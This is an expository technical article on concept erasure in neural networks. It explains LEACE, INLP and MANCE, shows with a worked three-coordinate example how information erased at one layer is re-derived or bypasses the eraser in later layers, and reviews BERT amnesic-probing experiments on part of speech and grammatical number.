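# How erased information returns in later layers of a neural network

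## Linear erasure and the residual stream

Concept erasure changes a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute from an input, so that a chosen property of the input no longer shows in them. Researchers use erasure to stop a classifier from relying on a person's gender or race. They also use it in experiments, removing a property at some point in the network to see how the output changes. However, a property erased at one layer can often be read again at the next.

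In skin-cancer screening, for example, clinicians place a small adhesive ruler beside a lesion to record its size, and they tend to measure the lesions that worry them. As Attia and Mukherjee explain in *CAMEO* (2026), a ruler in the photograph therefore correlates with malignancy for reasons unrelated to how the lesion looks. A classifier trained on such photographs can learn to treat the ruler as a sign of melanoma. *Reveal to Revise* (2023) reports classifiers that relied on rulers, band-aids and skin markings in a public collection of lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC).

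Suppose an engineer finds that a trained classifier relies on rulers in photographs, and she wants to fix this without retraining it. She collects photographs with and without rulers, finds the direction in one layer's activations along which the two groups differ, and projects it out, so that every photograph has the same value along that direction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes this kind of edit for colourful band-aids, with no further training of the network. But the ruler is still in the photograph, and the earlier layers have already turned its edges and tick marks into activations along many other directions. The layers after the edit may therefore still be able to recover information about the ruler.

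A *concept* is a property of the input that people can label and look for in activations, such as the presence of a ruler or a word's part of speech. An *artifact* is a concept that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't evidence for it. Researchers test whether a layer's activations carry a concept by training a *probe*, a separate model that predicts the concept from the activations. A *linear probe* uses only a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant.

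A probe can succeed on a concept that the network does not use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) pasted a synthetic microscope lens into some melanoma photographs and audited a classifier that had been trained without the lens. The more strongly the lens correlated with melanoma in the audit photographs, the more importance the linear probe assigned to the lens, up to 12% of the total across all the concepts and diagnoses they tested. Because probes measure what is readable at a layer, finding out what the network relies on takes an intervention, which is much of the appeal of erasure.

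### When linear probes fail

*Linear erasure* edits activations so that no linear probe can predict a concept from them better than a constant guess. For example, if the concept is "contains a ruler" and one photograph in five contains one, the constant guess is a probability of 20% for every photograph.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a simple test for this condition. Let $x$ be the vector of activations and $Z$ the concept label, with one 0-or-1 entry per class. The following statements are equivalent:

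- No linear probe of $x$ beats the best constant guess at predicting $Z$.
- Every class has the same mean activation: $E[x \mid Z=j] = E[x]$ for all $j$.
- Every coordinate of $x$ has zero covariance with every entry of $Z$.

One half of the proof is short. The usual training losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex in the probe's prediction, so by Jensen's inequality a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's mean activation. If all classes share one mean, this lower bound is the loss of a constant guess, and no choice of weights gets below it. For the converse, suppose that the best linear probe under cross-entropy has all its weights at zero. Then the slope of the loss in each weight must be zero there as well, and that slope is proportional to the gap between the mean of one class and the mean of the rest. The covariance condition is the same fact in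 other notation, because

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(E[x_i \mid Z=j] - E[x_i]\big).$$

"Better" in this theorem means a lower average loss. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) point out in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that accuracy can behave differently. For example, a coordinate might equal +1 in nine out of ten photographs with a ruler and −9 in the tenth, with the signs reversed for photographs without one. Both groups then have a mean of zero, so no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the constant guess. Yet the rule "positive means ruler" is right nine times out of ten. Real activations are seldom this lopsided, but probe accuracy somewhat above chance after erasure does not by itself mean that the eraser failed.

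### INLP and LEACE

The older method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), achieves linear erasure over repeated rounds. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project out the directions its weights use, and train a new classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no classifier does better than guessing the most common class. One round is rarely enough because several directions usually carry part of the concept.

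In the "Null It Out" test on word vectors with a male or female bias, 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A network with one hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. The paper also warns that the protection holds only over the dataset as a whole, so an eraser can hide gender across all professions together but leave it readable among nurses.

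Belrose and colleagues could do without the repetition, because their theorem identifies exactly what has to go. Let $\Sigma_{XZ}$ be the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. An edit that multiplies the activations by a matrix $M$ and adds a constant achieves linear erasure if and only if $M\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Many matrices satisfy this. *Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE) is the choice that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

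$$x' = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mu)$$

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left:

1. Centre: subtract $\mu$, the mean activation over the dataset.
2. Whiten: multiply by $W$, which stretches and squeezes the activations until every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate.
3. Project: apply $P$, the orthogonal projection onto the column space of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. This keeps only the part of the whitened activation that covaries with the concept.
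4. Unwhiten: multiply by $W^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $W$, to return that part to the original scale.
5. Subtract the result from $x$.

For a yes-or-no concept such as the ruler, this reduces to something more intuitive. Let $\delta$ be the mean activation with a ruler minus the mean without one, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which for simplicity has an inverse. Then

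$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta .$$

The fraction is, up to scale, the score that a least-squares linear probe would give the photograph. LEACE subtracts that fraction of the mean difference. A plain orthogonal projection along $\delta$ would also equalise the means, but it would remove each photograph's entire coordinate along $\delta$, including variation unrelated to rulers. LEACE uses the other coordinates to identify some of this unrelated variation and keeps it. The general formula also works for concepts measured on a scale, such as the size of a galaxy, if the loss is squared error.

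LEACE removes few dimensions, at most $k-1$ for $k$ classes, because the class means can differ along at most $k-1$ independent directions. INLP removes the weight directions of its classifiers, which generally do not align with the differences between class means because the weights also compensate for correlated noise. Each round therefore tends to leave part of the difference for the next round to remove.

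Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE and INLP on 18 part-of-speech tags in BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that a single projection along the difference of two class means hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

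An eraser must completely remove the directions it targets. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares LEACE and INLP with softer filters that only shrink a direction, and notes that a newly fitted probe can cancel the shrinking by using larger weights.

A small edit is useful in experiments because a change in the network's output is then less likely to come from damage to other information. But it also leaves nearly everything else in the activations intact, including anything a later layer could use to compute the concept again.

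### What reaches the later layers

Many modern networks are residual networks. They consist of a chain of *blocks*, and each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it:

$$r_i = r_{i-1} + f_i(r_{i-1})$$

Here $r_0$ is the embedding, the vector into which the network first converts the input, and $f_i$ is the computation inside block $i$. The running sum $r_i$ is the *residual stream*, and the path that carries $r_{i-1}$ unchanged around $f_i$ is a *skip connection*. After $n$ blocks, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all $n$ block outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, as a result, whatever a block adds to the stream in a transformer, the architecture of most language models, stays there unless a later block cancels it.

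A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer keeps a separate residual stream for each token position. Each transformer block has two parts, attention and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), and each part has its own skip connection. Attention consists of several *attention heads*, each of which takes information from the streams at some positions and adds it to the stream at another. The MLP is a small two-layer network with a nonlinear function in the middle, and it acts on each position separately. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) gives the equations for both parts.

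Some recent models do not follow the single-stream equation. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes frontier language models that keep several residual streams in parallel and learn to mix them, and *GHC* (2026) gives the usual number as four or fewer. In such a model, an eraser that edits one stream leaves the others unchanged.

An erased concept can return in two ways. In *re-derivation*, later layers compute the concept again from information that the edit left in place. In *bypass*, the concept reaches the later layers by a path that the edit did not touch.

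Where the eraser is applied determines how the erased concept can return. If it edits the whole residual stream after block $i$, at every position, later blocks receive only edited activations, so the concept can return only if they re-derive it. If it edits only the output of block $i$, the stream becomes $r_{i-1} + e(f_i(r_{i-1}))$, where $e$ is the eraser, and the skip connection carries $r_{i-1}$ forward with its information about the concept intact. If it edits a single position, an attention head in a later block can copy the concept from a neighbouring position. A probe at a later layer can't distinguish these cases, because it detects only that the concept is present. Distinguishing them requires knowing exactly where the edit was applied, or making further edits to block the alternative paths.

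Linear erasure removes only what a linear probe can read. A later layer can take information about the ruler that remains in a nonlinear form and make it linear. This re-derivation is consistent with the data-processing inequality, by which no computation on the edited activations can increase the information they hold about the ruler. As Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell point out, the inequality does not generally hold for what a restricted family of probes, such as linear ones, can read.

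In a variant of their illustration, four equal clusters of activations lie in the four quadrants of a plane, symmetrically about the centre. The ruler photographs occupy two opposite quadrants and the rest occupy the other two. The two classes have the same mean, so linear probes fail. But a four-way classifier that reports the quadrant still identifies the ruler photographs perfectly, and a softmax layer, the usual last step of a classifier, is enough to build one.

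In one experiment, a linear eraser removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies so well that linear classifiers predicted it at most 2% better than the majority guess. But a softmax classifier with four to eight output classes recovered almost all of the gender information when it was trained together with a second classifier that predicted gender from its output. Because this training explicitly aimed to recover gender, the result shows that a later layer can recover erased information, but not that it usually does. In a milder test with pairs of professions, classifiers trained only to predict the profession leaked far less gender information.

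LEACE's guarantee therefore covers only linear classifiers applied at the edited layer. It doesn't cover the next MLP, which is nonlinear, so an engineer who wants the concept removed from later layers has to erase it again there. Belrose and colleagues do this at every layer, in a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*.

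## A small network in which an erased artifact returns

Three activations are enough to make an erased concept come back. Let $z$ be the artifact: +1 if a photograph contains a ruler and −1 if it doesn't. Let $s$ be an unrelated feature, also +1 or −1, such as whether the lesion is on the left or right side of the body. Both values of each are equally likely, and $z$ and $s$ are independent. At some layer, the residual stream holds

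$$r = (z,\; s,\; zs).$$

The product $zs$ is +1 when $z$ and $s$ have the same sign and −1 when they differ.

### Erasing the ruler and computing it again

To apply LEACE, start with the class means. Photographs with a ruler have the mean $(1, 0, 0)$, because $s$ and $zs$ both average to zero among them. Photographs without one have the mean $(-1, 0, 0)$. The mean difference is therefore $\delta = (2, 0, 0)$. The three coordinates each have variance 1 and do not correlate, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, and the overall mean $\mu$ is zero. LEACE then gives

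$$r' = r - \frac{2z}{4}\,(2, 0, 0) = (0,\; s,\; zs).$$

It deletes $z$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Both classes now have a mean of zero, so no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the constant guess of 50%. Accuracy can again be better than chance, because the rule "ruler if $s + zs$ exceeds 1" is right for three of the four combinations of $z$ and $s$. But a probe trained with cross-entropy ends up with zero weights, so it does not learn this rule.

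The four combinations are the whole population here. With real photographs, an engineer has to estimate the means from a sample, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee then covers that sample but doesn't automatically extend to new data.

Suppose the next block is an MLP with two hidden units. It computes $u = s + zs$ and adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) - 1$$

to the coordinate that LEACE emptied. ReLU is a common nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

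| $z$ | $s$ | $zs$ | $u$ | ReLU($u$) | ReLU($-u$) | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The output equals $z$ in every row. The sum of $s$ and $zs$ is 2 or −2 when there is a ruler and 0 when there is none. The two ReLUs together give the absolute value of $u$, which removes its sign, the only part that depended on $s$. After the block the stream is $(z, s, zs)$, as it was before the edit, and a linear probe detects the ruler without error.

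The block reads only $s$ and $zs$, so it adds $z$ whether or not the stream has been edited. In the unedited network, the stream becomes $(2z, s, zs)$. Later layers can thus restore an erased concept without adapting to the edit.

The weights in this example are hand-picked, so it shows only that a network can re-derive erased information. How often trained networks do so is an empirical question. *LEACE* leaves open whether training a network with the erasers in place would push it towards nonlinear codes of this kind.

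A second eraser after the block removes $z$ again. The same formula works because the stream is the same as it was before the first eraser. In general, the activations would have changed and the eraser would need to be refitted. But the result is again $(0, s, zs)$, from which another block with the same weights can compute $z$. Even with an eraser after each of ten blocks, every block could still compute $z$ internally and act on it.

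This matters most for a block that comes after the last eraser. If the final block computes $z$ and adds $0.5z$ to the malignancy score, the diagnosis depends on the ruler. Concept scrubbing as *LEACE* defines it allows this, because it erases the concept from the activations that enter each block but not from the last block's output.

### Three places to edit

The eraser above edited the whole stream, so the network had to recompute the information about the ruler. If the edit is narrower, that information can bypass the eraser. Suppose one coordinate of the stream holds $2z$ before a block. The block multiplies this by 1.5 and adds the result, $3z$, to the stream. Without any edit, the coordinate then holds $5z$.

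An *output edit* erases the concept from the block's output before it is added to the stream. A *stream edit* erases the concept from the resulting sum. A *read edit* erases it only from the copy of the stream that the block takes as input, leaving the stream itself unchanged.

| Placement | What the block adds | What the stream holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | $3z$ | $5z$ |
| Output edit | $3z$, which the eraser sets to 0 | $2z$ |
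| Stream edit | $3z$ | $5z$, which the eraser sets to 0 |
| Read edit | 0, because the block reads 0 | $2z$ |

After an output edit or a read edit, the skip connection still carries $2z$ forward, and a linear probe on the stream detects the ruler perfectly. Output edits at every later block wouldn't help, because the $2z$ was in the stream before any of them and no block cancels it. A single stream edit removes the ruler information, at least until a later block re-derives it.

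The effect of a read edit also depends on what the block computes its $3z$ from. If it uses $s$ and $zs$, as in the previous example, the block still adds $3z$ when the edit hides the $2z$, and the stream ends up with $5z$.

Papers do not always make clear where the eraser acts. The pseudocode for concept scrubbing in *LEACE* overwrites the whole state at each layer, which is a stream edit. In the paper's language-model experiments, however, the eraser acts on each block's input immediately after normalisation, a rescaling step between the stream and the block, which makes it a read edit. By the arithmetic above, any information about the concept that the embedding added to the stream can then stay there up to the output layer.

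### The limit on what later layers can recover

The *mutual information* $I(x; z)$ measures how much the activations $x$ reveal about $z$ to a reader with unlimited ability to decode them. For the ruler it ranges from 0 bits, when $x$ and $z$ are independent, to 1 bit, when $x$ determines $z$. Suppose the later layers compute their state $h$ from the edited activations $x'$ alone. The data-processing inequality then gives

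$$I(h; z) \le I(x'; z).$$

In the small network, $s$ and $zs$ each carry 0 bits about the ruler on their own. Together they carry the full bit, because $s \cdot zs = s^2 z = z$. So LEACE removed no information about the ruler from the stream, and the next block only changed the form of that information.

If a path $b$ goes around the edit, the later layers compute $h$ from both $x'$ and $b$. The bound becomes $I(x', b;\, z)$, so these layers can recover only what survives the edit or bypasses it. In the second example, the output edit leaves 0 bits in the output, but $b = 2z$ carries the whole bit.

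So if an edit at one layer removed all information about the ruler from the whole state, no later layer would need an eraser. The whole state includes every token position and every parallel stream that later blocks read.

Such an edit is easy to find for the small network. Deleting both $z$ and $zs$ leaves the stream as $(0, s, 0)$, which is independent of the ruler. The next block then computes $u = s$, and its output is $1 - 1 = 0$ for every photograph.

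In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) give a general criterion for an ideal edit of this sort. The edited representation must be independent of the concept, and a decoder given it and the concept label must be able to rebuild the original activations exactly. They prove that a representation with both properties keeps as much information about the original as independence allows. Their method trains an encoder and decoder towards these two goals, but training on a finite sample may not achieve them, and the proof applies only to an encoder that does.

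Keeping only $s$ satisfies the criterion, since $s$ and $z$ together determine $(z, s, zs)$. Keeping only $zs$ also satisfies it, because $s = z \cdot zs$. Both choices retain one bit, but a classifier that needs to know the side of the body can use only the first. So even an eraser that provably keeps the most information may keep it in a form that later layers can't use.

The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. An artifact violates this by definition. Suppose that half of the photographs contain a ruler, and that the lesion is malignant in 80% of those with a ruler and 20% of those without. If the edited state carries no information about the ruler, any classifier that uses it must flag the same share of both groups as malignant. If that share is 50%, the classifier misses at least 30 of the 80 malignant lesions in every 100 photographs with a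 ruler. In every 100 without, only 20 lesions are malignant, so at least 30 of the 50 flags are wrong. Any share between 20% and 80% gives the same minimum number of total errors, and a share outside that range gives more. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 70%, while calling lesions malignant when there is a ruler and benign otherwise gives 80%.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) makes the general point that if the task and concept labels correlate, keeping what predicts the task may mean keeping some ability to predict the concept. One response is a weaker constraint, such as the one in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, which applies within each class of the task. Here, the ruler would have to be unreadable among malignant lesions and, separately, among benign ones. A state that held only the diagnosis would meet this constraint, but later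 layers could still use the diagnosis to guess correctly 80% of the time whether a ruler was present.

### Why a linear eraser falls short

Ravfogel and colleagues analyse the gap between linear erasure and full removal with a version of mutual information for limited readers. For a family $V$ of probes, the *V-information* is

$$I_V(x \to z) = H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid x).$$

Here $H_V(z \mid x)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that probes in $V$ can reach when given $x$, and $H_V(z)$ is the lowest they can reach with a constant prediction. A *log-linear* classifier computes a weighted sum for each class and turns these sums into probabilities with a softmax (or, for two classes, a logistic function). Activations are *log-linearly guarded* if their V-information for log-linear probes is close to zero.

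In the small network, the mutual information between the stream and the ruler is 1 bit before the eraser, after it and after the next block. The V-information for log-linear probes drops from 1 bit to 0 at the eraser and returns to 1 bit after the next block. It can rise again because the block applies a function that no log-linear probe can compute.

Earlier work on erasure had assumed that a network's final classification layer, at least, would be safe, because it is linear. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, this is true of the scores but not of the softmax that follows them. The coordinates $(s, zs)$ repeat the earlier four-quadrant example, which makes the difference easy to calculate. Give its four-class softmax classifier the weights $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$, one pair for each quadrant. Every score has a mean of zero both with and without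 a ruler. After the softmax, the class probabilities satisfy

$$(p_1 + p_3) - (p_2 + p_4) = z \tanh^2 \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $p_1 + p_3$ is 0.79 for every photograph with a ruler and 0.21 for every photograph without one. Larger weights bring these numbers closer to 1 and 0. A second linear classifier that takes the softmax outputs as inputs can recover whether a ruler is present by adding two of them.

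The paper's general theorem applies to any concept for which linear boundaries divide the activation space into $K$ regions, each containing only one value of the concept. For any such concept, the predictions of some $K$-class softmax classifier reveal the concept almost completely, even if the activations are log-linearly guarded. Real activations rarely divide this cleanly, though BERT's vectors for the biographies nearly did.

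Ravfogel and colleagues prove a reassuring result for classifiers with only two output classes, but it requires a stronger premise. The activations must be guarded against probes that output one of two fixed probabilities, which amounts to thresholding. The small network doesn't meet this condition, because thresholding $s + zs$ gives the correct answer three times out of four.

They also bound how much a two-class linear classifier's outputs can differ between the two groups, measured by adding up the differences in how often it gives each output. If both values of the concept are equally common, this total is at most four times the accuracy advantage that linear probes have over guessing. Here the advantage is 25 percentage points, so the bound is 1. The rule "$s + zs$ exceeds 1" reaches this bound because it is true for half of the ruler photographs and none of the others, so the frequency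 of each of its two outputs differs by 0.5 between the groups.

*LEACE* contains a practical example of a classifier using what linear erasure leaves behind. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's final vectors for the biographies and measured the gap between men and women in how often a profession classifier recognised their true profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, its accuracy rose slightly, from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The softmax may not be the whole explanation, since gender could also have stayed linearly readable within single professions.

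### Erasers tested against nonlinear probes

LEACE leaves information about the ruler in the covariance of $s$ and $zs$. The covariance is +1 with a ruler, because $s$ and $zs$ are then always equal, and −1 without one. An eraser that also used covariances would detect this difference.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, build such an eraser. Its strongest variant, MANCE++, works in three stages:

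1. Apply LEACE, which equalises the class means.
2. Project out the two directions along which the covariance matrices of the two classes differ most.
3. Train a nonlinear probe to predict the concept, and move each activation vector a small step in a direction that weakens the prediction. Repeat this for 60 rounds, with a newly trained probe every eight rounds.

In the small network, stage 2 projects out the directions $s + zs$ and $s - zs$. Together they span everything that LEACE left, so the stream becomes $(0, 0, 0)$. This permanently erases the ruler, but it also erases the side of the body. Losing two directions matters far less in a language model, where activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

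Stage 3 targets information that doesn't show up in covariances. For example, if $t$ is another independent feature and the stream after LEACE holds $(s, t, zst)$, all means and covariances are the same with and without a ruler, but the product of the three numbers is $z$. To limit damage to other concepts, MANCE takes each step only along directions in which nearby unedited activations also vary.

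Avitan and colleagues tested the method on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts at the middle layer of each: the gender of a biography's subject, the safety of a response, and sycophancy. Then they trained fresh nonlinear probes on the edited activations. They also required that accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender, fall by no more than three percentage points. Under that limit, the probes beat the majority guess by these margins on average:

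| Eraser | Probe accuracy above majority guess (points) | Model–concept pairs at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear eraser | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

MANCE++ could not stay within the limit for the other two pairs. For gender in Llama-3.2 3B, a nonlinear probe had 88.9% accuracy after LEACE and 53.9% after MANCE++, the same as always guessing the majority class. The restriction on directions seems to account for much of the improvement, since a version that took steps of similar size without it left 9.8 points of leakage. For methods that run in rounds, the paper reports the round with the least leakage on the test data, so the results look somewhat better than an engineer could expect on new data.

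All of these probes read the edited activations. Avitan and colleagues report no test at a later layer, and their probe is a small network with 128 hidden units. In Gemma-2 27B they edit layer 23, halfway through the model. *LEACE* argues that if no probe in a family can predict a concept, the network can't use it either, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the network. A 128-unit probe is much less expressive than the upper half of a 27-billion-parameter model, so later blocks could still use a concept that the probe can't read. A later-layer test would be possible with MANCE, because it keeps the original number of dimensions and its output can go back into the model. Obliviator can change that number, and the next layer then can't accept its output.

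d_model, a group that trains language-model agents to research model internals, asked them to invent erasers that would beat existing ones under the same experimental constraints. It reports that the new erasers outperform LEACE against nonlinear probes while making edits that are just as targeted. Its announcement does not mention later layers. The result is again evidence about what probes can recover at the edited layer, which is not enough to apply the data-processing argument.

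*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear reader without damaging the activations, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. The small network suggests why. With $k$ unrelated features and the product of $z$ with all of them, any $k$ of these $k+1$ numbers have the same distribution with and without a ruler, so an eraser would have to examine all of them jointly. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. But later layers would be unable to decrypt it too, so an eraser meant to keep the concept from those layers only has to hide it from computations they can perform.

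A comment on the d_model announcement offers a small piece of evidence that trained networks use the nonlinear remainder. The commenter removed the difference in class means between helices and strands, two common shapes within proteins, from ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. A further edit that also targeted the shape of the two classes' distributions lowered the likelihood that the model gave to the correct amino acid by 2%. This drop is expected if later layers use the remainder, but the larger edit could also have caused it by damaging something else.

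## Part of speech in BERT, removed at one layer

To test directly whether a trained network recovers an erased concept, one can erase it at one layer, let the later blocks run as usual, and train new probes on their output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this for BERT in *When Bert Forgets How To POS*. Theirs seems to be the earliest layer-by-layer measurement of recovery.

Recovery was a side question for them. They mainly wanted to know which properties of words BERT uses when it predicts a word, and they called their method *amnesic probing*:

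1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the activations carry the property.
2. Remove the property with INLP, until a newly trained linear probe scores within a percentage point of always guessing the most common class.
3. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure how much worse it predicts words.

If the predictions get worse, BERT may have relied on the property, but a large edit can also worsen them whatever it removes. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, removing the same number of random directions instead. They also appended the true labels to the edited vectors and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy returned to its original level, the missing labels were enough to explain the loss. They acknowledge that INLP could still have removed other information, and that the labels could compensate for that damage.

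One of the properties was coarse part of speech, with 12 tags such as noun, verb and determiner (words like "the"). Their version of BERT has 12 blocks and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. They tested it in two settings. With words visible, BERT reads the whole sentence, and the probe reads the vector at the word's position. With words masked, BERT receives a mask token in place of the word and must infer the word from the rest of the sentence. At the last layer, a linear probe picks the right tag for 92.3% of visible words and about 84% of masked ones. Always guessing the most common tag is right 31.8% of the time. INLP removed 264 directions in the visible setting and 240 in the masked one to bring probes down to that baseline.

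### Probing the layers after the edit

To test for recovery, Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at one layer, trained a new probe on each later layer, and repeated this for every layer. They compared each probe with one trained on the same layer of the unedited network.

When the words were visible, removing part of speech at any one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes at later layers by only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points. A loss of that size leaves a probe at the last layer about 80 to 87% accurate, although a linear probe at the edited layer could do no better than guessing. Removal in the upper layers lowered accuracy by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

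When words were masked, the pattern reversed, and the tags were harder to recover if they had been removed in the lower layers. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1% accuracy, at best about ten points above the constant guess. Elazar distinguishes "reversible" from "irreversible" removal in the slides for a talk on the work, *Amnesic Probing* (2021).

When the words are visible, later layers probably re-derive the part-of-speech tags. Elazar and colleagues edited the layer's whole output, so no skip connection carried the tags around the edit. They left two kinds of special marker unedited, one at the start of the input and one that separates sentences, because they had not fitted INLP to them. Later attention heads could read from these markers, but a few vectors shared by the whole sentence are an unlikely source for every word's tag.

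### The visible word as a possible source

The part-of-speech information more likely comes from the word itself, though the experiment did not test this. Most words have one usual part of speech, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that ambiguity is relatively rare. If a later block can still identify a vector as belonging to "the", it can compute "determiner" again.

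Linear erasure doesn't prevent this. It gives nouns, verbs and determiners the same mean vector, but the words within each class can still have distinct vectors. INLP left more than 500 of the 768 dimensions untouched, more than enough to hold such differences. An MLP can then map each word, or each small group of words, to its tag, much as the four-way classifier recovered the ruler from its quadrants.

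Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much of a word's identity survives in unedited BERT. They trained a function to map a token's vector at some layer back to its input embedding, then picked the closest match among the tokens of the same sentence. This usually found the right token but became less reliable with depth. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues found that in RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, the part-of-speech information already in a word's embedding faded in the later layers, while information from context lasted longer.

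This fading would explain why BERT recovers less after removal in the upper layers. But upper layers also have fewer blocks after them, and that alone could limit recovery.

BERT has to infer a masked word's part of speech from the context, because the mask token is the same for every word, as Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. *exBERT* (2019) masks the verb "escape" in one sentence and follows the vector at the mask through the layers. At layer 1, the vector most resembles those of punctuation marks and determiners, which are the most common tokens. Some information about verbs appears at layer 5, but the vector doesn't clearly resemble a verb's until layer 6.

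This makes the poor recovery after removal at layer 2 somewhat puzzling. If the tag has barely formed by then, there should be little to remove, and later blocks should still be able to infer it from the context. One possible explanation is that INLP also damaged other information. Its classifiers use anything that correlates with the tag, and Elazar and colleagues give a word's position in the sentence as an example. Little else distinguishes a mask token at layer 2, so losing its position could impair everything that later attention heads do with it. Removing random directions might have shown how much of the loss came from the size of the edit, but the recovery test compared the edited network only with the unedited one.

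Recovery is easier to explain when the tag is removed in the upper layers. By then the vector at the mask may already contain a guess at the missing word, from which later blocks could derive the tag as they would from a visible word. This is also conjecture. Elazar and colleagues do not explain the reversal and call for further research. They also tested phrase boundaries and named entities, for which the masked results show no consistent trend across layers.

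Elazar and colleagues say that INLP removes only an approximation of part of speech, because its classifiers can also rely on features that merely correlate with the tags. They therefore advise caution in drawing causal conclusions from their results.

### A concept that returns from another word

Lasri and colleagues studied a case in which bypass is much easier to see. In the sentence "The boy that holds the keys ... to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go". The verb is masked, so BERT has to get the subject's number from "boy". They used INLP to remove grammatical number at one layer and at only one position, either the noun or the masked verb.

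Removal at the noun reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, while removal at the masked verb reduced it only after layer 9. The likely reason is that the noun's number is still being transferred to the verb in the earlier layers. An edit at the verb then has little effect, because attention heads in later blocks bring the number in again from other positions. Once the transfer is over, an edit at the noun no longer has much effect, but an edit at the verb removes information that no later block replaces.

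They blocked attention between positions over ranges of layers to find how information about number reaches the verb. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb from attending to the noun, and by up to 40 points when they stopped every token from doing so. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence, and an eraser that edits only the noun and the verb could miss it.

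The edits seem to have done little general damage. Directions that INLP had found for verbs had almost no effect when Lasri and colleagues removed them from nouns, and vice versa.

### Recovery and word prediction

Elazar and colleagues also measured how removing part-of-speech information at each layer affects the final word predictions, after subtracting the effect of removing the same number of random directions. When the words were visible, removal had its largest effect at layer 11, where it lowered accuracy by 41 points. At some other layers, it improved accuracy. When the words were masked, removal had the largest effects around layer 3 and at layer 12.

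These results roughly match the recovery test. When the words are visible, tags removed in the lower layers return later, and word prediction depends on the tags mostly in the upper layers. When the words are masked, removal in the lower layers is hard to reverse and harms prediction. Lasri and colleagues found a closer match for grammatical number, where accuracy fell in the same places where later probes could no longer recover the number. However, general damage to the activations would also lower both measures, so the match does not prove that recovery protects the predictions.

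*LEACE* repeats the single-layer experiment with a much smaller edit, which removes 17 dimensions instead of INLP's 360. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at one layer at a time, with words visible, and then ran the rest of BERT. LEACE had only a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP's effect was largest at layer 6.

INLP's effect peaked at layer 6 here but at layer 11 for Elazar and colleagues, perhaps because the controls differed. Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of a random edit as large as INLP's, whereas the random edit in *LEACE* removed only 18 dimensions. Much of the peak at layer 6 could be damage that an equally large random edit would also have caused. The peak at layer 11 is more trustworthy because it appears with both erasers.

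Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech on BERT's predictions is concentrated in layer 11. They contrast this with earlier work in which linear probes predicted part of speech best from lower layers. The concentration in layer 11 could also be due to recovery. BERT may use part of speech in lower layers too, but later blocks could compute it again after an edit removes it there. An edit at layer 11 would then have a larger effect because only one block comes after that layer.

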